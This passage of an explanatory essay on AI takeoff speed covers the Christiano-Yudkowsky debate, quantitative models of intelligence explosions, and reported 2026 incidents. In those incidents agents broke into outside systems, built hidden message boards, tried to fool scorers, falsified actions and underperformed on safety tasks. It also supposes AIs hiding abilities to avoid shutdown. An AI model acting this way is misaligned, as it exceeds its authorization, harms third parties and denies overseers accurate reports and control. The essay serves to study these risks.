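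Yudkowsky answered that heavy spending on a field doesn't mean heavy spending on the part that turns out to matter. The world had spent a great deal on machines for travel before the Wright brothers, but very little on anything like their aeroplane. He thought the decisive AI could be an odd prototype at the edge of a trillion-dollar industry. Christiano's argument therefore depends on investors knowing roughly which methods lead to powerful AI, as well as having plenty of money. It is much stronger if the decisive system is just a larger or better-trained version of a product that many companies already sell.

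### The search for a bet

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept describing people with gradual views as surprised by events without saying in advance what would happen. He wanted to settle some of this with a bet. They tried for about two hours without finding one, largely because their predictions were similar until shortly before the end. Both expected steady growth, but Yudkowsky expected it to be followed by everyone's sudden death.

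Christiano and Yudkowsky compared their expectations for Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. Christiano guessed that its value might climb quickly to under $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he shouldn't be very surprised if it stagnated for five years or if programmers everywhere were using it within two. He might have bet on "literally anything else" over a smooth rise, but he worried that competition could keep a company's earnings far below the value of its products.

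Christiano then suggested betting on whether world output would grow by 10 percent in some year before the world ended, which he thought very likely. Yudkowsky said that such growth would count in Christiano's favour if AI had clearly caused it, but not if the world was recovering from a pandemic. The problem with the bet was that Yudkowsky could win only if the world ended without such growth. They couldn't agree on a measure of AI progress either. Christiano proposed tracking how quickly the computation needed for a given task falls, and Yudkowsky replied that this would be interesting to know but was not obviously relevant to anything important.

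A few months later they did make a bet, on whether an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad before 2025. The Astral Codex Ten essay says Yudkowsky thought a win slightly more likely than Christiano did, and recommends moving only a little towards Yudkowsky's view if an AI won. That seems right, because steady improvement could also produce a win if it were faster than Christiano expected.

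The debate didn't produce a clear winner. Afterward, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus lowered the chance that Christiano's output test would come true by about four points, to 69 percent. In a small survey of readers, the median position moved from 5 to 7 on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky). Christiano himself still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, so even someone who agrees with him has good reason to prepare for a takeoff that leaves no time for trial and error.

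### Warning shots that people miss

*Takeoff Speeds* predicts that extremely powerful AI will arrive in a world where strange things are already happening and people are probably alarmed. A warning shot would be the clearest example of such an alarming event, but it would help only if people understood what it meant and responded effectively.

Yudkowsky doubted that they would. He pointed to Covid, which arrived in fairly predictable waves and got everyone's attention. By September 2021 the rich countries had most of the vaccine they needed but were not rushing to build more factories for everyone else, and the American drug regulator was still slow. He accused Christiano of imagining that a frightened world would adopt the policies that people worried about AI already favour.

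The pandemic showed that a visible danger can quickly lead governments to take extreme measures, such as closing schools and borders. But governments chose measures they already understood and left many slow procedures in place. After an AI accident, a government might similarly ban the product involved without restricting the training of stronger models.

Some signs would also be ambiguous. Yudkowsky imagined an early AI that partly understands its situation and avoids doing a few things its operators would consider bad. He expected the operators to be pleased with its good behavior. He thought that if they did recognize the danger, they would stop and try to align the AI but fail, and then they or someone else would go ahead anyway.

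He gave another reason why a gradual takeoff might produce no warning shot. An AI that can hide 95 percent of what it does will come before one that can hide everything. The earlier AI would expect people to catch it if it misbehaved, so it would do nothing suspicious. Even if its ability to hide improved gradually, its behaviour would change suddenly once it became confident of success.

This assumes that the weaker AI judges its own abilities well. An AI that could hide 95 percent of its actions but believed it could hide them all would act too early and reveal itself. A gradual takeoff gives more AIs a chance to make this mistake, so it probably makes a warning shot more likely, but nobody can count on one that is both clear and survivable.

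### Output as an alarm

Christiano's test is also a poor guide to how much time people have left. Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that the point of no return, after which people can no longer prevent a catastrophe, can come before economic growth speeds up. For example, an unfriendly AI might do most of a company's research and have copies running in other countries, while selling almost nothing. People could lose their last chance to stop the AI while the economy was still growing 3 percent a year.

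Regulation could also keep progress from showing up in the statistics. Yudkowsky thought AI might destroy the world before the average person could buy a self-driving car, because governments have to approve the car. He thought vaccine design was already far ahead of the procedures for selling vaccines, and that much the same was true of houses and aircraft. Faster design would therefore add little to output until an AI was powerful enough to bypass governments.

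Suppose that the first year's AI would add 5 percent to world output once people everywhere were using it, and that each later year's AI would add twice as much as the previous year's, reaching 80 percent in the fifth year. If approval and adoption take four years, the statistics for the fifth year show a gain of only 5 percent, which could be mistaken for a recovery from a recession. If nobody can stop the fifth year's AI, the economic data will have given almost no warning, even though the technology improved at a steady rate.

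An AI could widen the gap by hiding its abilities. The Astral Codex Ten essay describes a hypothetical AI whose IQ starts at 200, doubles every six months, and must reach 800 before it can build a weapon capable of destroying humanity. If it expects people to switch it off once they know how close it is, its best plan is to seem less intelligent for a year. Output would grow more slowly than the AI's abilities allowed, and then sweeping change would come suddenly.

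Christiano expected the effects to show up anyway. He listed factories, solar panels, robots, chips and mining equipment as things AI could help people make, and thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to build them. He also thought the effects could show up without most people using AI. He said Google was already about 1 percent of the American economy, and he could imagine it and its peers growing to 10 or 20 percent. This is a good reply to the claim that regulation would block all growth, but it doesn't show that the growth would come before the point of no return.

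Even if output rose first, people would need time to recognize the change. Output could double in four years by growing 5, 10, 25 and then 40 percent. The first year would look like an ordinary boom, and by the time anyone saw the figure for the second, half the period would be over. Christiano conceded that a year of 10 percent growth might come too late to be helpful.

Other economic signs might appear earlier. A reader of Kokotajlo's post suggested watching the share prices of companies such as Google, since investors would try to anticipate the profits. But Yudkowsky had noted that the market values of Tesla and Bitcoin had soared without much effect on housing or steel production, so a boom in AI shares could reflect a coming takeoff or only investors' enthusiasm.

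Technical measures avoid the economy's delays, but they are hard to interpret. Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend on a test of how well a program predicts text. The writer Gwern replied that no one had been able to tell from those scores which abilities would appear at which level. In the Astral Codex Ten essay's example, an AI's score on the test improves by one point a year. The AI is useless after 20 years and strong enough to take over the world after 21. Someone could have predicted both scores decades ahead without knowing which one would be dangerous.

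## Models that put numbers on takeoff speed, 2023 to 2026

Test scores are a poor guide to what an AI can do in the world, so in 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson measured AI by the share of people's work it could take over. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says about Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. He defined a cognitive task as any part of a job that uses the brain or that someone could do remotely, and he weighted tasks by their economic value in 2020.

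AI counts as able to do a task if businesses could profitably hand it over within a year and there are enough chips to replace everyone who does it. World output was about $100 trillion a year and about half went to workers, so AI at the 20 percent mark could add roughly $10 trillion a year.

This interval begins well below human level and ends about where Bostrom's takeoff begins. Davidson thought AI at the 100 percent mark could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it wanted to, so in his model most of the warning time comes before human-level AI. He expected superintelligence less than a year later, because AI would increase the effort going into software research more than tenfold.

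### From 20 to 100 percent of cognitive tasks

Davidson's unit of progress is effective compute, which combines the amount of computation in a training run with the quality of the algorithms. If algorithms in 2025 get as much out of one operation as those of 2020 got out of ten, the same chips supply ten times the effective compute. For the largest training run,

*effective compute = software quality × operations per dollar × dollars spent*

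If all three double, effective compute rises eightfold.

He then guessed that training an AI that can do everything takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one that can do 20 percent, though he considered anything from ten to a hundred million times plausible. The evidence, from biology and existing AI systems, was weak.

Last, Davidson estimated how fast developers would cross this gap. He expected that without AI's help, effective compute would grow about fivefold a year at first. Part of that growth comes from giving the largest training run a bigger share of the world's AI chips, which can't continue indefinitely, so he expected growth to slow to about 2.5-fold a year. He then added AI's contribution to research on software and chips, and to the economy that pays for them.

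| Version of the estimate | Years from 20 to 100 percent |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation with human effort only | 8 |
| The same with more bottlenecks | 12 |
| With AI automating part of the work | 5 |
| Median of many simulations with varied inputs | 3 |

Automation therefore cuts the time by more than half. The simulations' median is even lower, partly because AI research might be easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

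After adjusting for things the model left out, Davidson gave about a 25 percent chance that the interval would last less than a year, 50 percent that it would last less than three years, and 80 percent that it would last less than ten. He called these estimates "massively in flux". They are now mainly of historical interest, since he made them when he thought AI could do less than 1 percent of cognitive tasks and his model's median date for human-level AI was 2043.

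Takeoff speed in Davidson's model depends heavily on how much computation human-level AI needs. His median estimate was 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms. Lowering it to 10³¹ raised the chance of a takeoff in under a year from 25 to 40 percent. When the requirement is low, the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips as takeoff begins, so developers can get much of the additional computation they need by buying or renting more chips. Some of the fastest takeoffs in the model therefore come mostly from increased spending, which outsiders could notice more easily than an algorithmic breakthrough.

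Open Philanthropy's report assumes that ability improves smoothly with research effort and that no fundamentally new kind of AI is needed. It leaves out training data and the delay between developing an AI and using it. Davidson pointed out that the model can't predict when an AI will understand its own situation or become better than people at deception. The model can estimate how long the dangerous interval lasts, but not when in that interval an unfriendly AI would reveal itself.

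### When software could run away by itself

Software could change faster than the other two parts of effective compute because improving it doesn't require building factories. It could also drive its own progress through recursive self-improvement. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that older technologies have had feedback loops too. For example, better chips run better tools for designing chips. Whether such a loop leads to an explosion depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find.

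Economists describe this with *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles. A doubling of software means that the same chips can do twice as much AI work. *r* is a measurable version of what Yudkowsky called returns on cognitive reinvestment.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the condition for an explosion follows in four steps:

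1. To double software once, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*).
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before.
3. After each doubling, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the last.

Each doubling takes less time than the last if *r* is above 1, and more time if *r* is below 1, even though AI is doing all the work. In the table, the first doubling takes three months. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as good.

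| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | about 160 months | about 43 months |
| 1 | the same | 30 months | 3 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | about 19 months | about 1 month |
| 2 | 0.71 times | about 10 months | about 4 days |

The difference between *r* = 0.7 and *r* = 1.2 is enormous after ten doublings but modest after one year. Software doubles about five times in the first year at *r* = 1.2 and about three times at *r* = 0.7, which would still be three years' worth of progress if software normally doubles once a year. Even an explosion that fizzles out could therefore use up much of the warning time. The length of the first doubling may matter as much as *r* for detecting an unfriendly AI.

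### Estimates of *r*

Researchers estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. For example, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that each year AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient and the number of staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold. That is 1.33 doublings of efficiency and 1.24 doublings of staff a year, so *r* is 1.07.

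He compares this with earlier estimates. Erdil and colleagues (2024) used data on chess programs, while Ho and Whitfill (2025) made separate estimates for language models and computer vision (software that interprets images). Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also relied on computer vision.

| Estimate | Data | Central value of *r* | Range |
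|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings take about ten months at the highest central value and about five years at the lowest. Almost every range includes values above and below 1.

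The data are also poor. Most of the estimates measure the computation needed to train an AI, but the number of AIs a company can use as researchers depends on the computation needed to run them. Tadepalli prefers figures for running AIs, but the best ones come from a few open models released over about a year and a half. Published rates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

Research input is hard to measure too. Counting only staff ignores the chips that researchers use for experiments. If total research input grew threefold a year instead of 2.4-fold, Tadepalli's *r* would fall from 1.07 to 0.84, which implies a slowdown instead of an explosion. All these estimates also describe years when people did nearly all the research, so applying them to AI researchers assumes that improvements will keep getting harder to find at about the same rate.

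### When people still do some of the research

Calculations with a single *r* treat doubling the number of AI researchers as equivalent to making them twice as good. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates efficiency, the amount of work AI does per chip on tasks it can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all.

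In his model, an explosion requires AI to learn new tasks and to need less compute per task, both at a fast enough rate. If AI needs less compute but never learns the remaining tasks, the people doing those tasks limit progress. If it learns new tasks but needs as much compute for each, the company has to spread the same chips over more and more work.

Tadepalli estimates AI capability using data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of task that an AI completes in half of its attempts, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. This length doubled about every 131 days from 2023 to 2025. Tadepalli calculates from the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the research work that people still do. If people were doing half the work, their share would fall to 20 percent after one doubling and 8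 percent after two.

After removing the part of this trend that came from larger training runs, he gets a return of 3.45 for capability. Like *r*, it has to exceed 1 for an explosion. The return for efficiency is 1.07, much closer to that threshold. In 200,000 simulations with varied inputs, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. The rate of efficiency progress matters most. Explosions never occurred in the fifth of the simulations where it was slowest, but occurred in 85 percent of the fifth where it was fastest.

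The capability result seems less secure than the figure of 3.45 suggests. It assumes that AI research tasks have much the same mix of lengths as METR's test tasks. If real research includes more projects that take months, each doubling would free people from less of their work. On the other hand, the model never lets AI do all the research, and it treats an AI with better judgement than any human researcher as only a gain in efficiency.

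### Years of progress in one year

Davidson and Houlden estimate how much faster AI progress would go once AI can do all AI research. They give about a 60 percent chance that a software explosion would fit more than three years of recent AI progress into one year. The size of the explosion depends on the speedup when full automation begins, on *r*, and on how far software is from the limits of efficiency. If efficiency could double only five more times, for example, it would stop at 32 times its starting level however high *r* was.

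Three years of progress in one year would shorten the warning time considerably but might not eliminate it. In the earlier worked example, people could still respond in time at up to eight times the ordinary pace. The 60 percent estimate covers speeds both below and above that limit. It also assumes that AI does all the research, which past data on *r* can't establish.

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, used the same type of growth model in the takeoff forecast for *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of how superintelligence might arrive. An important part of the forecast is AI with superhuman "research taste", or judgement about which ideas are worth trying. If a company can run 100 experiments a month and five lead to improvements, an AI that chose well enough to make 20 succeed would quadruple the number of improvements without more chips. That assumption makes a hard takeoff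 more likely because it offers a way around what is probably the strongest objection to a software explosion.

### The compute bottleneck

A company can copy an AI researcher cheaply, but every copy needs chips to test its ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90 percent of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. If thousands of AI researchers had to share the same chips, many would have to wait to run their experiments.

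Suppose people spend half of a ten-day research project thinking and writing code, and the other half waiting for experiments to finish. An AI that thinks and writes code a hundred times as fast would still take just over five days, so research would go only about twice as fast. To do much better, the AI would have to learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments. People already do this when chips are scarce, but nobody knows how far it can go. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily research labour can replace experimental computation, and their results ranged from hardly at all to quite easily.

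Some algorithms also work well only in large training runs. In research that Cunningham and colleagues discuss, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimated that algorithmic progress made training about 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale but 2.5 times at the scale of the leading models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with a formula:

*capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T*

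Here *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computation used for training. If *T* stays at 10, improving *A* from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, and improving *A* any further does nothing.

This is a serious problem for predictions based on past values of *r*. Software improved while training runs were growing four- or fivefold a year, and some of the gains may have depended on that growth, which an explosion on a fixed stock of chips would not have. Tadepalli's model doesn't address this problem, because it leaves out computation for training and experiments.

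High-quality data could also run short, particularly for skills where answers are hard to check. But AI systems may be able to produce much of their own training material, so data seem a less certain obstacle than chips.

### The length of a round

Even if *r* is above 1, each round of improvement takes time. In the table, the doublings at *r* = 1.2 shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 27 months. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026, treats this as an artefact of models in which every improvement immediately helps to produce the next.

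Ord defines the generation time as the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but developing a better way to train a large model takes months, and replacing the most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. He proves that ability can't become infinite by a particular date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. He thinks it will almost certainly stop shrinking at some minimum.

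He therefore expects an explosion to go through phases. Progress starts at the steady pace that human researchers can manage. It accelerates as AI takes over and generations get shorter, then settles at a new, much faster pace once they can't get any shorter. Eventually intelligence levels off near some limit, which might be well below the greatest physically possible.

A minimum generation time rules out infinite growth but not a hard takeoff. If a generation always took three months and each one squared the AI's ability score, a score of 2 would become 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 within a year. People would have only four generations to notice that something was wrong. Ord recommends that AI companies report their generation times, which would at least let outsiders know how many such chances to expect.

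### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, tested whether AI's contribution to research was strong enough in September 2026 to keep progress accelerating without more staff or chips. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and asked how much each extra point would have to speed up research for this to happen.

Their calculation tests whether a one-point gain in the index leads to another. They assume that both software efficiency and research effort have been tripling every year, which makes *r* equal to 1, so 15 percent more research effort eventually makes software about 15 percent better. Past data suggest that this raises the index by about one point (6.5 × 0.15). A one-point gain that raises research productivity by 15 percent therefore eventually produces another gain of about the same size. If each point adds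 more than 15 percent, progress accelerates by itself.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain was about 9 percent per point. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly found that AI made engineers any faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken about a ninefold gain, and Cunningham and colleagues think that even fourfold is very likely an overestimate.

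At 9 percent, each point produces only about 0.6 of another, so the loop would die out on its own. But if staff and chips keep growing, a loop of that strength could eventually make software progress about 2.4 times as fast as it would be without the loop (1 / (1 − 0.585)), which would shorten the warning time.

The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect has been growing. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each recent point would have added 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Engineers' estimates of their own productivity are too rough to rule this out. However, a fourfold gain in engineers' work produces a smaller gain in overall research, because research also needs chips. The finding is reasonable evidence that the loop wasn't self-sustaining over the period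 as a whole, but weak evidence about the newest models.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe how an acceleration could be real but temporary. Suppose training an AI involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process becomes free, the total cost only halves. Similarly, AI might become excellent at optimizing programs, where results are easy to check, but hardly improve at discovering new kinds of algorithm. They expect such growth spurts, and observers could easily mistake one for the start of a lasting explosion.

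### Chips and money

Over a longer period, AI can also help supply the chips that software research lacks. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops could by itself keep progress accelerating. It gives about 50 percent for better software, 65 percent for better chip technology, and 80 percent for producing more chips. These are judgements about whether progress would accelerate, not how fast it would go.

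In the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model such feedback loops together. An advance in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and the resulting growth pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, software research becomes fully automated and AI takes over 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Growth then reaches a singularity, the point at which the equations give an infinite value, within six years.

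Basil Halperin co-wrote both this paper and the one by Cunningham and colleagues. The two results are compatible because the six-year result assumes that AI already does all software research, while the September calculation uses AI's contribution when people still did much of it. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough, so the outcome again depends mainly on the assumed speed of automation.

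Most of the growth would come near the end of the six years, as in the earlier example of falling recalcitrance, so the takeoff would be less soft than its length suggests. On the simplest curve of this kind, output would take three of the six years to double for the first time.

Feedback through chips and money would still probably give more warning than an explosion in software alone. Companies have to order equipment, build factories and find electricity, and outsiders can see much of this. Governments could also slow the process. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

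## How late misbehaviour was noticed in AI systems, 2025 to 2026

Estimates of takeoff speed suggest how much time people might have, but not how quickly they would notice that something was wrong. Some evidence about that now comes from 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly broke into computers that their developers hadn't meant them to touch, mostly while trying to complete tests. The companies later published many of the dates.

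| Incident | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When outsiders learned of it | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents set up a hidden message board | From 12 May | About 26 May | August | OpenAI took the service that hosted it offline on 5 July; agents built another on 8 July |
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July and stopped all use of the main model on 25 July |
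| OpenAI agents took over parts of OpenAI's research systems | 19 July | 19 July | August | OpenAI began stopping the tests the same day |
| An OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September (government), 24 September (public) | The government closed the portal on 15 September |
| OpenAI agents made thousands of edits to a German wiki | From mid-May | Some weeks before September | Early September | OpenAI confirmed it in September and promised rules for disclosure |
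| Anthropic's Claude models broke into three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July (evaluation partner and victims), 30 July (public) | Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July |

### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack on it arose from ExploitGym, a test of how well an AI can break into software. To measure its models' full ability, OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards switched off, in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of those 198 were probably impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat.

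Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

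OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several earlier signs. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. The staff on duty traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after a service crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

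Someone at OpenAI had seen a warning sign 46 days before the attack, and the security staff had seen one 14 days before. According to OpenAI, its incident-response leaders hadn't grasped the significance of the agents' communication even after the crash. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the signs as ones the company missed or failed to act on. People had noticed the behaviour but treated it as a problem with one test and one piece of software.

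Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack itself, then announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, while investigating an alarm about different agents. Its responders found stolen Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Without that alarm, OpenAI might have taken longer than nine days to trace the attack.

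The alarm about the other agents came at 12:03 on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. That is quick for people, but in those five and a half hours the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. An AI that wanted to avoid oversight could have used that time to try to disable the monitoring.

Working out why the agents had attacked took longer. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had gone to Hugging Face to get the test solutions. On 26 August, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, still described the agents as looking for the solutions. More than six weeks after the attack began, investigators hadn't agreed on the motive, even though they had more than a thousand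 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. Judging whether an AI is unfriendly depends on answering this kind of question.

The investigation was limited because Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". In about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined, they found that an agent had falsified some actions, all on a small scale, because it wrongly believed that the scorer would check how it had got its answers. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed with records of tool use changed the logs its monitors see, and that it found little evidence that the models were trying to fool human reviewers. Wijk and colleagues didn't check the claims in OpenAI's report.

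OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring, and says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a serious problem, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. The pause matters more than the faster alarm, since staff already had an alarm on 27 June and let the test continue. OpenAI made the one-day estimate itself, after studying the incident closely, and the next incident may look different.

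### Breaches found months later

During an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending. When the agent couldn't get some of the data, it broke into the Medicare portal, which publishes statistics about Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the breach occurred on 18 June and that OpenAI discovered it on 11 August, 54 days later. OpenAI took another 30 days to tell the government. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that the company attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

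It then sent its warning to a public mailbox for security tips. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, says the email went unread for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September and closed the portal that evening. The prime minister's office didn't hear about the breach until 19 September.

Of the 89 days between the break-in and the closure of the portal, OpenAI took 54 to notice and 30 to tell the government, which took about five to confirm the problem and act. A faster technical investigation would have helped, and so would an earlier email admitting how much OpenAI still didn't know. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, accepted this at a parliamentary inquiry. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach "might not have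 been discovered" without the company's email. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the government is investigating why its systems missed it.

Anthropic's breaches also went unnoticed for months. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing its tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's first announcement. By the next day it had found all three breaches in a review of 141,006 test runs. The earliest dated from April, at least 12 weeks earlier. The two victims it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

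The evidence was already in Anthropic's records. In one run, the model reasoned that what it was about to do would be a real attack if it was on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it wasn't. The 12 weeks therefore reflect how long Anthropic went without checking for this kind of breach, more than how hard the breach was to find. Detection can be very fast when someone has already built a check for the right problem. In the same incident, the model uploaded a malicious program to a public software library, and the library's automatic security system removed it after about an hour, though by then it had run on 15 real systems.

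A developer can also notice misbehaviour without disclosing it. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* says that OpenAI's agents had been active on a German programming wiki since mid-May and reportedly made over 15,000 edits. Outside researchers published the evidence in September. OpenAI said it hadn't disclosed the incident because it was "similar" to others it had shared. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites Reuters as reporting that the company's leaders had known for weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that unnamed employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had done so.

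Disclosure has probably become faster since then. OpenAI published its first cases under a new framework on 17 September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The deadlines are six business days for incidents ready for disclosure and 12 for those needing a minor investigation, according to an Australian official's email quoted by Information Age. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes a case that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, a few weeks after it happened. An agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, but never ran them. The deadlines shorten the time between noticing an incident and disclosing it, but they can't make OpenAI notice it sooner.

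### A model held back before release

Testing can also catch a relevant fault before a model reaches the public. On 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of its authorization in internal tests. OpenAI accepted a commercial cost by holding the model back.

This is encouraging, because a company under pressure to release a product could easily have dismissed the results. But holding back a release prevents only the harm a model would do after release. The model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and it did the damage during a test. If takeoff happens inside a company that uses its best models for its own research, checks just before release could come too late.

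### Reasoning that reveals less

Developers found much of this misbehaviour by reading the models' chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. OpenAI went back over millions of records from training and testing and found that cheating had increased during the training that produced the Hugging Face prototype. It also found that the models' reasoning was "highly explicit" about trying to deceive the automatic graders. A model that revealed less in its chain of thought would be much harder to catch.

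Fortune reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought reveals. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's alignment researchers, who noticed that on safety research, Astra was adding unnecessary steps, abandoning solutions that worked, and reporting obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. In most of these sessions, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to do badly, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment.

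The researchers then gave Astra matched programming tasks, describing some as safety research and others as AI capabilities research. It completed about 10 percent of the hidden items on the marking scheme for tasks they called safety research, and about 16 percent for those they called capabilities research. Telling it to be careful widened the gap by half. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, didn't show the effect.

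This doesn't establish that Astra was trying to hold back safety research. Marcus Williams, also quoted in the article, says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thinks a simpler explanation is that Astra finds such tasks suspicious but doesn't want to refuse openly. Whatever the reason, the underperformance would slow the research that people need for their response, and a single session could never reveal it. Researchers would first have to suspect a difference, then score nearly 500 independent items of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10 and 16 percent.

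### Tests that models recognize

A model might also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI, reported in 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent over one training run.

How much this weakens testing depends on which tests the model recognizes. In the earlier example of an unfriendly AI that slips once in a hundred tests, a thousand clean tests left about a 0.001 percent chance that the AI was unfriendly. If it recognizes a random 20.6 percent of the tests and never slips in those, the other 794 still cut the chance to about 0.009 percent. But the 20.6 percent could also include every test in which it would otherwise misbehave, and then the thousand clean results would be no evidence that it is friendly.

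Models can behave either better or worse in tests than in real work. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* summarizes an OpenAI post of 3 December, which says that more capable models notice signs of an artificial environment and adjust to what they think developers expect. But the post also mentions a study in which models that reasoned more about how people would judge them heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar tests.

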